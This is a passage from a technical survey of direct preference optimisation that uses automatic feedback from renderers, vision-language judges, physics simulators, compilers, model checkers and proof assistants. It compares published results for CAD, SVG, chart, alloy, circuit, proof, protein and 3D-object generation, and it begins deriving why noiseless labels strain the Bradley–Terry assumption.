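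Suppose the description specifies a flat slab with two identical cylinders rising from it. Sequence A produces this and scores 9. B makes one cylinder slightly too wide and scores 7, C places the cylinders too close together and scores 6, D has only one cylinder and scores 4, and E fails to render. The filter removes E, which leaves six possible pairs, such as A over D or B over C. Five samples for each of 1,000 descriptions could make 10,000 pairs, but Wang and colleagues end up with about 1,500 a round.

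DPO then trains on the text of the two sequences and doesn't use the pictures. Scoring pictures also helps with the many-to-one problem, because two sequences that produce the same picture should get the same score even if they are written differently.

Each round has five passes of DPO over the pairs and one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the original data, which keeps the model writing valid sequences. The next round samples from the updated model. Five rounds took about two and a half days on four GPUs.

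### Results against GPT-4o and Text2CAD

Wang and colleagues compared CADFusion with GPT-4o, which was given eight worked examples in its prompt, and with Text2CAD, a specialised model from 2024 trained on about 150,000 examples. GPT-4o also scored how well each picture matched its description. The table includes CADFusion before any visual feedback, and its last row is calculated from the two above it.

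| Measure | GPT-4o | Text2CAD | CADFusion, fine-tuning only | CADFusion, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rank (lower is better) | 3.22 | 2.97 | 2.03 | 1.86 |
| Chamfer distance (lower is better) | 68.50 | 30.23 | not reported | 19.89 |
| Judge's score out of 10 | 5.13 | 2.01 | 7.69 | 8.96 |
| Outputs that failed to render | 74.26% | 3.37% | 4.84% | 6.20% |
| Judge's score with failures counted as 0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 8.4 |

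The last row is needed because the judge's averages evidently exclude failed outputs. If failures had scored zero, GPT-4o could have averaged at most 2.6, since only about 26% of its sequences rendered. Multiplying each average by the share of outputs that rendered puts GPT-4o below Text2CAD but leaves CADFusion far ahead of both.

Text2CAD produces fewer failed outputs than CADFusion (3.37% against 6.20%). Wang and colleagues observe that it tends to oversimplify shapes, and a model that writes simple boxes and cylinders has fewer chances to make an invalid sequence. For the measures that Text2CAD's developers had introduced, they also gave it the advantage of expert prompts with step-by-step sketching instructions, while CADFusion worked from ordinary descriptions. When Text2CAD received the ordinary descriptions, its Chamfer distance, which compares points on the generated surface with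 the nearest points on the target surface, rose from 30.23 to 235.91. With prompts of intermediate detail, Text2CAD also did slightly better at reproducing the reference extrusions (an F1 score of 93.56 against 92.79), although its Chamfer distance was then 146.15.

The conference version corrected CADFusion's own Chamfer distance to 19.89, which replaces the higher number in older copies. The earlier calculation compared whole distributions of shapes instead of matching each output with its target. Wang and colleagues explain that it gave an upper bound, which made their model look worse.

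The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker evidence of how well general models can design parts, because GPT-4o had to write in a specialised text format that it knew only from eight examples. With three examples, about 92% of its outputs failed. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, well behind current ones.

CADFusion's judge score rose from 8.76 after one round to 8.89 after three and 8.96 after five. Its failure rate was 4.42%, 4.21% and 6.20% at those points. Counting failures as zero gives scores of 8.37, 8.52 and 8.40, so nearly all of the gain came in the first round and the last two rounds brought no improvement.

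### How far to trust the judge

Wang and colleagues used different models for labelling and grading because a model may favour outputs that its own scores helped to shape. This keeps LLaVA-OneVision from rewarding CADFusion for quirks learned from LLaVA-OneVision's own labels, but the two judges could still share blind spots. Both are vision-language models that receive similar instructions and a single image from one angle, so neither would detect a hole in the hidden side of a part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the single view as a limitation and explain that current vision-language models became less accurate when given several images.

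The judge is also likely to miss small errors in size. *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes visual feedback as lossy and unable to resolve dimensional errors. Its system revises CAD code without training the model, using both a vision-language judge and exact measurements from the geometry kernel, including the part's volume and outer dimensions. CADFusion's designs for a single description differ mainly in thickness, width and the size of holes and cutouts. If the samples used for training vary in the same way, many of the pairs will differ mainly in dimensions that the judge can't measure reliably.

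Human rankings provide a check that doesn't depend on either model. Six judges ranked the outputs of the four systems in the table on about 50 distinct samples. They clearly preferred both versions of CADFusion to GPT-4o and Text2CAD, but the version with visual feedback beat the fine-tuned version by only 0.17 of a place. If those two always took neighbouring places, that lead would mean winning about 29 of 50 direct comparisons, and a fair coin gives at least 29 heads in 50 tosses about one time in six. The evidence that visual feedback improved the designs therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o's scores. The full system also had five extra passes of supervised fine-tuning, and no control run had those passes without DPO, although they probably matter little after the first 40.

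Wang and colleagues also tried one round of training on pairs that people had scored. GPT-4o gave the resulting model 8.28, compared with 8.76 for the model trained on machine-scored pairs. They suggest that human scores may be more accurate but that it is hard to keep several annotators consistent. Inconsistent labels would weaken the training signal. But GPT-4o is a vision-language model, so the gap could also mean that its scores are closer to LLaVA-OneVision's than to people's. Nobody ranked the two models' designs by eye, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

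The failure rates are harder to attribute to the grader's preferences, because a sequence either renders or it doesn't. After training on human-scored pairs, 17.03% of outputs failed to render, against 4.42% with machine-scored pairs. Something about the human-scored data made training worse, possibly inconsistency, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many pairs people scored or how often the scorers agreed. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run. The experiment shows that a cheap automatic judge can produce usable labels, but not that machine labels are better than careful human ones.

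### Vector graphics and charts

Recent work on rendered output mostly uses reinforcement learning. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (2026) lists examples for charts, web interfaces, slides and vector graphics. DPO is less common, but two studies apply it to rendered pictures and score them differently from CADFusion.

In *IntroSVG*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from CADFusion's, train a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to turn text into SVG code. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model both to draw and to criticise its rendered drawings. For DPO, the model generates five drawings for each of 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores them all. A drawing that renders always beats one that doesn't. When both render, the one with the higher score wins if the gap exceeds a set minimum. Training makes three passes over the pairs at a beta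 of 0.1.

DPO made little difference. The main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. Supervised fine-tuning cut FID from 71.10 to 30.15, and DPO then cut it to 29.76. Letting the finished model criticise and redraw its own work up to three times lowered it to 26.18, about nine times the improvement from DPO. The other measures followed the same pattern. For example, a score for how well the image matched the text rose from 0.2472 to 0.2480 with DPO, and to 0.2529 with redrawing.

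None of these measures uses GPT-4o's scores, so the evaluation is more independent of the training judge than CADFusion's. But the measures may also miss qualities that GPT-4o scored highly. FID measures resemblance to a collection of images, and a drawing can follow its prompt more closely without looking more like the collection. DPO slightly improved first drafts on every measure reported, though most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning before it.

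Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025), in *Enhancing Chart-to-Code Generation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, train a model to write a plotting script that reproduces a chart from a picture. Their method, Chart2Code, gets most of its inferior outputs by having GPT-4o add faults to a correct script. GPT-4o changes one aspect at a time, such as the colours, the data or the labels, so each version has one more fault than the last. There are six aspects, so a version with two faults scores 4. The model being trained also writes one script for each chart, and a separate vision-language model, trained for the purpose, gives the rendered result one point for each aspect that matches the original chart.

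Training ran for three rounds, with 300 charts and about 7,700 pairs in each. The smallest of the three models has two billion parameters. On ChartMimic, a benchmark of charts from outside the training source, 48.8% of its scripts ran before any training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 34.2%, and DPO with the strictest pairing rule raised it to 53.1%, so most of DPO's gain in working code was a recovery of what fine-tuning had lost. The similarity of the charts, scored by GPT-4o out of 100, fell from 22.6 to 19.8 after fine-tuning, then rose well above its starting point to 31.4 after DPO.

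### Choosing which outputs to pair

The three systems make different choices at almost every step:

| | CADFusion | IntroSVG | Chart2Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs per prompt | Five samples | Five samples | One sample and about nine edited scripts |
| Scorer for samples | LLaVA-OneVision | GPT-4o | A trained visual evaluator, with or without a comparison of the code |
| Rule for a pair | Higher score wins, after filtering | Higher score wins by a minimum gap | All combinations, without ties |
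| Outputs that fail to run | Removed | Lose to any that render | Score 0 |

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a way to see the effect of such choices. For each output, they compare the share of its pairs that it wins with the share predicted from the current policy's implicit rewards. A DPO step raises the output's probability if it wins more often than predicted and lowers it if it wins less often. An output that appears in no pair gets no signal. The result ignores the fact that outputs share model weights, so it describes the data's direct effect on each output's probability, not the total change.

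At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the predicted share is one half. Take the five slab designs again, with the failed sequence E counted as the worst. The direct push on each design is then proportional to its wins minus half its comparisons:

| Pairs used | A (9) | B (7) | C (6) | D (4) | E (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten pairs | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| All pairs without E | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | none |
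| Best against worst | +0.5 | none | none | none | −0.5 |
| Best against worst without E | +0.5 | none | none | −0.5 | none |

Using all the pairs draws on every sample, but it also raises the probability of B, a design with a visible fault, because B is better than most of the alternatives. Pairing only the best design with the worst raises only A. Random pairs resemble the full set on average but vary more from prompt to prompt. In the full set, C won as often as it lost, but removing E makes it lose more often than it wins. How DPO treats an output therefore depends on the other outputs in its group as well as on its own quality.

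#### How many samples

Sampling more outputs per prompt raises the chance of finding a good one to prefer. If a policy gets a description right 20% of the time, two samples contain at least one correct design 36% of the time, five samples 67% and ten samples 89%. Each extra sample takes as much computation to generate and render as the last, but raises this chance by less. More sampling helps little with prompts that the policy almost never gets right, and prompts that it always gets right provide no useful rejected outputs.

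Kim and colleagues study a version of this choice called best-of-K, which compares the best of K samples with one further independent sample. In a simplified linear model, they find that this can strengthen the training signal, especially when the policy is still far from the target. Close to the target, however, their formulas show that the loss curves less sharply with best-of-K than with two ordinary samples, so each pair provides less information about the best weights. The argument for large groups is therefore strongest early in training.

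They then tested whether better preferred outputs improve an eight-billion-parameter chat model. The first version was trained on an existing preference dataset. For the second, they replaced the preferred answers with the best of several samples from the starting model, as chosen by a reward model. The third continued from the second, with the best of the second version's samples as the preferred answers. The second version beat the first in only 52.7% of comparisons and the third beat the second in only 52.1%, but the third beat the first in 58.6%. The result supports the general principle, but these were ordinary chat answers with nothing to render, so it gives little guidance on the size of the effect for CAD or graphics.

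The source of the outputs also matters. Samples from the policy show the mistakes it actually makes. Chart2Code's edited scripts are easy to produce and contain faults of known severity, but some may be faults the model would rarely make, and lowering the probability of text it would never write achieves little. Zhang and colleagues found that the model needed its own scripts to keep improving between rounds, while the edited ones provided structured references between its attempts and the correct code.

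#### How large a gap to require

A vision-language judge may give the same picture a 7 one time and a 6 the next, so a small gap in scores is weak evidence of a difference in quality. Suppose each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The judge then ranks two designs correctly 64% of the time if their true scores differ by half a point, 76% if they differ by one point, and 98% if they differ by three.

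Requiring a minimum score gap removes many of the doubtful labels. Pairing the best sample with the worst has a similar effect because it selects the widest gap in each group. Both methods discard pairs with small differences, which matter more as the policy improves and its samples become alike. A fixed threshold might then discard most of the data. Averaging several scores for each picture would keep these pairs, and under the same assumption four scores would halve the error. This multiplies the number of judgements but requires no extra sampling or rendering.

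Pairs can also be filtered by requiring two different scorers to agree. In the strictest version of Chart2Code, a preferred script has to score higher both on its rendered chart and on how closely its code matches the reference in text, layout, chart type and colours. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this brings larger improvements from fewer pairs. For the two-billion-parameter model, that is true on ChartMimic, where GPT-4o's similarity score was 31.4 with both scorers, 29.9 with the visual scorer alone and 28.2 with the code comparison alone. On test charts from the same source as the training data, however, the visual scorer alone reached 34.3, compared with 32.8 for both scorers. At least in this case, requiring agreement appears to help the model generalise beyond the, source of its training data.

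#### What to do with failed outputs

A failed output makes an attractive rejected example because no judge is needed to label it: a sequence that draws nothing is almost certainly worse than one that draws the part. Such pairs also directly train the model to avoid invalid code. CADFusion removes failures, so its DPO stage has no such pairs, and it depends on the supervised passes to preserve validity.

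The drawback is that pairs with failed outputs can displace more informative comparisons. If E is always the rejected output, the model learns that A is better than broken code but learns nothing about the number of cylinders. This is a particular risk with best-against-worst pairing when failures are common, because the worst sample in most groups will have failed to run. In IntroSVG the rule probably decides few pairs, because more than 99% of the finished model's drawings render. A model that fails half the time would need a limit on the share of pairs that include a failed output, or separate sets of pairs for validity and quality.

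A failure also doesn't show exactly which tokens caused it. A 300-token sequence may fail because of one wrong token near the end. DPO compares whole outputs, so it lowers the probability of the correct operations in the failed sequence along with the mistake, except in any opening it shares with the preferred sequence. Pairing a failure with a nearly identical valid sequence reduces this problem, because the error then accounts for more of the difference between them.

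## Preference pairs from simulators and formal checks

A compiler, a proof assistant or a phase calculation always gives the same result for the same input, unlike a vision-language judge. A small difference between two outputs is therefore as repeatable as a large one, and averaging several runs adds nothing.

An evaluator can give the same label on every run and still be wrong, because it measures only what its program computes. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) reports that 28.4% of the GPT-4 circuit designs that passed an automatically generated set of tests did not work correctly. Extending the tests to reach more of the code cut this to 7.6%.

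### Alloys scored by a phase calculation

In *Preference Learning from Physics-Based Feedback*, Ghosh, Holgate and colleagues (2025) trained three open language models to propose superalloys, metals that stay strong and tough at high temperatures. The target alloys have two phases: a matrix whose atoms form a body-centred cubic (BCC) lattice, and small particles of an ordered version of that lattice, called B2. Each output is a short text that gives the compositions of the matrix and the particles, and the share of the volume that the particles fill.

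The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on about 55,000 combinations of known ingredients taught them to sample evenly from the whole range of designs, good and bad. The evaluator is Thermo-Calc, a program that predicts which phases an alloy will contain at a given temperature. Ghosh and colleagues ran it on each design at temperatures from 373 to 2,273 kelvin (100 to 2,000 °C) and subtracted penalties from zero:

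- 1,000 if BCC and B2 never exist together at any temperature
- 100 if BCC is not the first of the two to form on cooling
- 10 if there is no B2 at 373 kelvin
- 1 if other phases ever exceed 10%
- the smallest mismatch in size between the two lattices, usually 0.1 ångströms or less

Each penalty is larger than all the later ones combined, so the first item on the list where two designs differ determines which scores better. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so penalties of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would have produced the same labels.

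All the designs are responses to the same request, so any two can form a pair. Ghosh and colleagues sampled 5,000 designs from each fine-tuned model and ranked them. They used each of the top 1,250 as the preferred output in 100 pairs, drawing the rejected outputs at random from the designs ranked below it. This produced 125,000 pairs, and they trained the models on them once at a beta of 0.5. A design outside the top quarter is therefore never preferred. The design ranked 1,251st is rejected about 29 times on average, as often as the lowest-ranked design, and only about 14% of the pairs compare two designs from the top quarter.

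The table gives the mean score before and after DPO, and how often a design from the DPO model beat or lost to one from the fine-tuned model.

| Model | Mean before DPO | Mean after DPO | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −215.9 | −175.9 | 52.1% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −220.4 | −206.7 | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | −218.5 | −268.7 | 42.3% | 52.4% |

The largest penalty dominates the mean, so if four in every hundred designs stopped failing the first condition, the mean would rise by about 40 points, as Llama's did. Ghosh and colleagues sampled at least 1,000 designs from each model. If the win rates are based on about 1,000 comparisons, Gemma's lead could easily be due to chance, Llama's lead is about two standard errors, and OLMo's deficit, the clearest effect, is more than three.

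OLMo failed even though, on held-out pairs, it separated preferred from rejected designs by a wider margin than Llama did. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much DPO had changed each model's probabilities when it wrote chemical symbols. For niobium, the KL divergence was 0.019 in OLMo, 0.003 in Llama and 0.0003 in Gemma. They conclude that the same update was too strong for OLMo, and suggest a higher beta or a lower learning rate for future work. The measurement shows where OLMo changed but doesn't explain why it got worse, because a model that had learned better chemistry would also have had to change its probabilities for these symbols.

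Larger commercial models scored better without further training. GPT-4.1, with twenty of the fine-tuned Llama's designs in its prompt as good and bad examples, averaged −53. A pair of Gemini 2.5 agents, one proposing designs and the other criticising them, averaged −20. But GPT-4.1's designs were repetitive. Half of its matrices combined molybdenum and niobium, and only 44 of 100 designs had a distinct pair of phases, against 100 of 100 for Llama after DPO. Ghosh and colleagues see the trained models as a starting point for searching the whole range of alloys, but concede that searching the fine-tuned model's outputs directly might be more efficient.

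The score covers whether an alloy can likely be made, but not how strong it would be. Thermo-Calc is also less reliable for mixtures of many elements that its databases cover poorly. The study used Thermo-Calc both to label the pairs and to grade the results, and included no physical samples, so a model that learned any systematic error in the program would appear to have improved.

Memorisation is another risk with this kind of feedback. *PLaID++*, which trains a language model to write crystal structures as text, reports that naive reinforcement learning made the model memorise the crystals labelled as good. The paper addresses this with a text format based on each crystal's symmetry.

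### Driving rules and a model checker

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues had already built preference pairs from logic instead of physics in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2024). They asked Llama2-7B for the steps of a driving task, such as turning right at a traffic light. The model then rewrote its steps using a fixed vocabulary of observations ("car from left") and actions ("turn right"), and a parser turned the rewritten steps into a controller, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them.

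A program called NuSMV combined this controller with a model of the junction and checked it against 15 traffic rules. The rules are written in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "whenever there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops". The response whose controller satisfied more rules became the preferred output in a pair of responses to the same task.

A simulator tries one sequence of events at a time, but a model checker covers every sequence that the junction model allows. Before training, Llama2's steps for a right turn were to move forward on green, check for cars from the left, check for pedestrians and then turn. The model checker NuSMV found a sequence in which the light turns red and a car arrives from the left just after the check for pedestrians, so the vehicle turns into the car's path. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues argue that a person reading the steps would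 hardly notice this flaw.

Training on about 3,000 pairs raised the share of the 15 rules that were satisfied from 60% to over 90%. The share also rose on tasks that were not in the training data. For cases without a formal model of the surroundings, the same researchers ran controllers in Carla, a driving simulator, and measured the share of runs that obeyed each rule. That share increased for all five rules they reported.

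After training, the steps for the right turn were to observe the light, check for a car from the left and a pedestrian on the right, and turn if there was neither. This controller satisfied all 15 rules, even though it never stops and its decision to turn doesn't depend on the colour of the light. US states generally allow a right turn on red only after a full stop, so none of the rules detected the omission. Counting satisfied rules also gives each rule equal weight, so a controller that ignores pedestrians can tie with one that ignores a stop sign. The alloy score instead ranks its conditions by importance.

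### Circuits, proofs and proteins

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from Verification*, worked with Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Their evaluator is a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks its outputs. GPT-4o wrote the testbenches, helped by a commercial simulator that reported which lines of a reference circuit the tests had not reached. When a test's expected output differed from the reference circuit's, GPT-4o changed the test. Commercial language models had also written the reference circuits, so a bug in a reference circuit could become the expected answer.

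This produced 6,704 usable testbenches. The model being trained wrote two versions of each circuit, and the one that passed more test cases became the preferred output. Wang, Yao and colleagues dropped the pair if either version failed to compile. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, 1,796 pairs remained.

On RTLLM v2, a benchmark of 50 circuits, DPO raised this model's share of working first attempts from 49.8% to 52.4%. Gains across the six trained models ranged from 0.8 to 2.7 points. Even the largest gain is little more than one circuit in 50, though chance is less likely to explain gains in all six models. Four of the six also became less likely to write code that compiles. For the largest of these four, with 14 billion parameters, the share of code that compiled fell from 95.2% to 85.2%. The preference pairs contained no compilation failures, so DPO gave the models no signal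 to avoid them.

Adding non-compiling code as extra rejected outputs roughly doubled the number of pairs to 3,560 but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's share of working first attempts to 49.3%, slightly below its level before DPO. CADFusion also leaves out failed outputs, and this experiment supports that choice, at least where failures would make up half of the pairs.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried labels that don't require running the circuit. Preferring the version whose text was more similar to the reference code gave 52.6% on first attempts, slightly better than the testbench labels. The testbench labels did better with five attempts at each circuit (66.4% to 62.0%) and with ten (69.0% to 66.6%). They also did better on a second benchmark, VerilogEval v2, at every number of attempts. It is unclear how much DPO contributed to the 66.4%, because the paper gives the model's five-attempt score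 before DPO as 64.5% in one table and 62.5% in another. PPO, with the proportion of passed tests as its reward, reached 49.3% on first attempts. The researchers suspect that PPO exploited the tests, but they offer no direct evidence, and the testbench labels for DPO came from the same tests.

A testbench checks only a sample of a circuit's behaviour, whereas the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *BFS-Prover*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs one tactic at a time. A tactic is a command that changes what remains to be proved. A search program tries several tactics at each point and continues from the valid ones. Once it finds a proof, each tactic in it can be the preferred output in a pair, and a tactic that caused an error at the same point can be the rejected one.

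Xin and colleagues applied DPO after ten rounds of expert iteration. DPO raised the share of problems solved on the MiniF2F benchmark from 70.38% to 70.83% with 2,048 passes of the search, and from 64.58% to 64.98% with 64 passes. They describe the improvement as consistent, but each gain amounts to about one of the 244 problems in the test set, and results varied by three to four points between runs.

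The choice of pairs may explain why. Lean already rejects invalid tactics during the search, so learning to avoid them mainly saves attempts. Choosing between valid tactics is the harder part of finding a proof, but valid tactics that don't lead to a proof never appear as rejected outputs. Xin and colleagues also set beta to 10. At that value, the model assigns a label a probability of 0.9 once the odds of the preferred tactic over the rejected one have grown by a factor of 1.25, whereas a beta of 0.1 would require a factor of 3.5 billion.

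Lean's feedback on each tactic includes whether it is valid and how many sub-goals remain to be proved. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) considers DPO for this feedback but adopts a policy gradient method, which can use the number of sub-goals itself as a reward.

Protein design relies on a less certain evaluator, a trained folding model whose predictions only a laboratory could confirm. An inverse-folding model proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. In *Protein Inverse Folding From Structure Feedback*, the folding model predicts the shape of each proposed sequence, and DPO trains the inverse-folding model on the resulting preferences. The average TM-score, which is 1 when two structures match perfectly, rose from 0.77 to 0.81 on a standard test set. Repeated rounds on difficult structures raised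 it by 79.5% relative to the baseline.

### What replaces the log-probability in diffusion models

DPO has also spread to shape-generating models that are not language models. *CADCrafter*, by Chen, Wei and colleagues, turns photographs of a part into CAD commands. An encoder learns to compress a sequence of commands into a vector, and a decoder learns to turn the vector back into commands. A diffusion model then generates the vector from depth and surface information extracted from the photographs.

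A diffusion model learns to estimate the random noise added to training examples. It generates an output by starting from pure noise and removing noise over many steps. Many different paths can lead to the same output, and the output's probability is a sum over all of them. A language model's probability is a simple product over tokens, but there is no practical way to compute this sum exactly, so the DPO loss can't be used as it stands.

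Both CADCrafter and the stability system below use a solution from 2024 called Diffusion-DPO. It replaces the probability of the output with the probability of a whole denoising path. Each step on the path follows a normal distribution, whose log-probability is minus a weighted squared error, plus a constant. The log-ratio between the policy and the reference model therefore becomes a difference between squared errors. Going through every step would be slow, so training picks one step $t$ at random, adds noise $\epsilon$ to the finished output $z$ to get $z_t$, and tests how well each network estimates that noise:

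$$d_\theta(z)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(z_t,t)\|^2$$

A negative $d_\theta$ means that the policy denoises this output better than the reference model does, which stands in for a rise in its log-probability. With $z_w$ as the preferred output and $z_l$ as the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,T\,w(t)\,\big[d_\theta(z_w)-d_\theta(z_l)\big]\Big)$$

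where $T$ is the number of steps and $w(t)$ is a weight for the noise level. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.20 on both outputs, and training changes the policy's error to 0.18 on the preferred output and 0.21 on the rejected one. The bracket is then −0.03. If $\beta T w(t)$ is 10, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, or 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start.

The formula is an approximation because it adds noise to finished outputs instead of following the paths the policy would take. Its beta values are also on a different scale from those used for language models. CADCrafter uses 20 and the stability system uses 500.

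Some newer generators estimate a velocity, the direction and speed at which noisy data should move to become clean, and the loss then compares errors in velocity. *SAM 3D* (2025), which reconstructs objects from photographs, uses this loss with human preferences. Its developers removed rejected examples from other kinds of generator, since their own model would not produce such outputs. Many existing methods rely on a denoising path, which makes them hard to apply to generators that need only a few steps. *FestDPO* (2026) instead approximates the DPO objective from samples.

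CADCrafter uses a CAD compiler as the evaluator. Chen and colleagues generated many vectors, decoded them into commands and sorted the vectors by whether their commands compiled. A typical failure is a sketch whose lines do not enclose an area. Chen and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs, each containing one valid and one invalid vector.

With a single photograph as input, 8.1% of outputs failed to compile without DPO and 4.2% with it. The share of correct command types also rose from 81.6% to 83.2%, and the median Chamfer distance fell from 0.072 to 0.049. The labels alone don't explain these gains in accuracy, because they only record whether an output compiles, and a plain cube compiles whatever the photograph shows. Perhaps sequences that fail to compile tend to have other mistakes too. The extra training could also have helped, but Chen and colleagues do not report a control run of equal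 length without preference pairs. Their main text also does not specify that both vectors in a pair come from the same photograph, which DPO's derivation requires for the partition function to cancel.

### Objects that have to stand

In *DSO* (Direct Simulation Optimization), Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether generated 3D objects would stay upright on a table. A compiler can check that a shape is valid, but not that it would balance. They started with TRELLIS, a model that generates a 3D object from a picture, using one network for the coarse shape and another for the details. They trained only the first network, because the coarse shape mostly determines whether an object balances.

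Li, Zheng and colleagues generated 312,000 objects, four for each picture, and placed each one upright on flat ground in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They deliberately chose people, animals and everyday objects, many of them tall or two-legged. They counted an object as stable if it came to rest tilted by less than 20 degrees, which only about 72,000 did. For DPO, they paired stable objects with unstable ones from the same picture.

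PhysComp, an earlier alternative, adjusts each finished object by following the gradient of a physical loss. On the 11 test objects on which TRELLIS did worst, PhysComp returned a result in 46.2% of runs under a 30-minute limit, and 80.3% of those results stood. TRELLIS with DPO always returned an object, and 82.6% stood. Its training is done in advance, so generating an object takes seconds. Li, Zheng and colleagues attribute the weakness of older gradient-based methods to slow and numerically fragile differentiable simulation. Stability also provides little useful gradient, since an object that nearly balances falls over just as one far from balancing does.

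#### Direct reward optimisation

The same paper introduces direct reward optimisation (DRO), which needs no pairs. Like DPO, DRO starts by expressing the reward as $\beta$ times a log-ratio plus $\beta\log Z(x)$. It then fits that expression to the simulator's result for each object separately, with the absolute difference as the loss. There is no second object to subtract, so $\log Z(x)$ does not cancel.

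Li, Zheng and colleagues get rid of it by noting that the numerical values of the verdicts are arbitrary, as long as "stable" has the higher one. Set the value for stable objects very high and the value for unstable objects very low, and the expression will always lie between them. For a stable object, reducing the difference then always means raising the expression, and for an unstable one it always means lowering it. The partition function and the reference model no longer affect the gradient. In terms of denoising errors, the loss for one object is

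$$s\,T\,w(t)\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|^2,\qquad s=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if the object stands}\\-1&\text{if it falls}\end{cases}$$

This is the ordinary training loss for stable objects and its negative for unstable ones, so the model learns to denoise stable objects better and unstable ones worse.

DRO's simplified loss, unlike DPO's, does not give a pair less weight as the pair becomes well separated, and it can fall without limit as the model gets worse at denoising unstable objects. Unlikelihood training has the same flaw, and in Rafailov and colleagues' test it left a language model repeating a single word. DRO also has no term that holds the policy near the reference model. Li, Zheng and colleagues rely on short training to keep the expression between the two values. They ran DRO for 4,000 steps and trained only a small set of added weights.

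Within those limits, it worked better than DPO. The test used 780 pictures of 65 objects:

| Training | Objects that stand | Average tilt | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRELLIS) | 85.1% | 14.1° | 0.0485 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on stable objects | 89.5% | 10.2° | 0.0440 |
| DPO | 95.1% | 5.4° | 0.0480 |
| DRO | 99.0% | 1.9° | 0.0440 |

About 116 of the 780 objects fell over before training, 38 after DPO and 8 after DRO. DRO also needed half as many steps as DPO. Both methods beat supervised fine-tuning on stability, so the unstable examples evidently carried useful information. The comparison of shapes is less certain because fine-tuning and DRO have the same Chamfer distance and match to every reported digit on a second measure of shape, which could be a copying error.

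Stability may suit DRO especially well because each object either stands or falls, so a preference pair contains no more information than two separate labels. DPO also gets no pair from a picture whose four objects all stand or all fall, while DRO can use all four. With a graded score like the one for alloys, this form of DRO would need a cut-off between good and bad, and would lose the order of designs within each group. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that DRO may suit diffusion models in general, but they tested it on only one generator and one property.

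DPO on a sixteenth of the objects, about 19,000, gave results comparable to the full run. Training on objects generated only from synthetic pictures still brought stability to 93.5% with DPO and 97.6% with DRO. The researchers also 3D-printed some of the objects and found that they stood, a rare check outside the evaluator. Much longer training led the model to put flat bases under its objects.

### Preferences across several stages

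Like many 3D generators, TRELLIS runs two networks in sequence. A preference usually concerns the finished object, but the operations between the stages may not be differentiable, which would prevent gradients from the last stage from reaching the first. The stages can be trained separately, but this can make the texture and geometry inconsistent.

*Circular-DPO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by passing the preference back as new training data. It first applies DPO to the stage that produces the final object, then samples from the improved model, decodes the samples into complete objects and builds new preference pairs from them. These pairs train the preceding stage, which therefore learns from finished objects. The operations between the stages only have to run forwards, like a renderer in a language model's training.

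*Circular-DPO* uses human preferences rather than a simulator's, so the labels are noisy again, and the method gives more weight to pairs it estimates to be reliable. Its loop would work equally well with a physical test, but the preferences are based only on the end result, so a good coarse shape can lose because of a flaw that a later stage introduced. The label then pushes the earlier stage away from a shape it got right. Improving the final stage first should make such cases rarer.

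## What DPO assumes about preference data

DPO's loss can be computed on labels from any source, but the proof that DPO finds the best policy under a KL penalty depends on conditions that real data may not meet. The labels must be noisy in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, and the ranking of two outputs must carry enough information about their quality. The pairs must also cover the outputs the model might write, and the model must be able to represent the optimal policy. Human labels roughly meet the noise condition, but labels from a compiler or simulator don't meet it at all.

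### Labels without noise

The Bradley–Terry model describes a judge who makes mistakes, often when two outputs have similar rewards and rarely when the rewards are far apart. Zeng and colleagues trace the model to a theory of choice in which the judge perceives each output's reward plus a random error, then picks the output that seems to have the higher reward. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice.

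A geometry kernel makes no such errors. When the two plates with IoUs of 1.00 and 0.83 are compared, the better plate wins every time, whereas the Bradley–Terry model, with IoU as the reward, predicts that it will win 54% of comparisons. The better plate would still win every time if the other scored 0.99.

The effect on training depends on how far apart the loss pushes the two outputs. Write $h$ for the log-ratio gap, which measures how much training has favoured the preferred output over the rejected one:

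$$h=\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If $y_w$ wins a fraction $p$ of many comparisons with $y_l$, the average DPO loss for the pair is $-p\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\beta h)=p$, so the best gap is

$$h=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a beta of 0.1, the optimum moves as follows:

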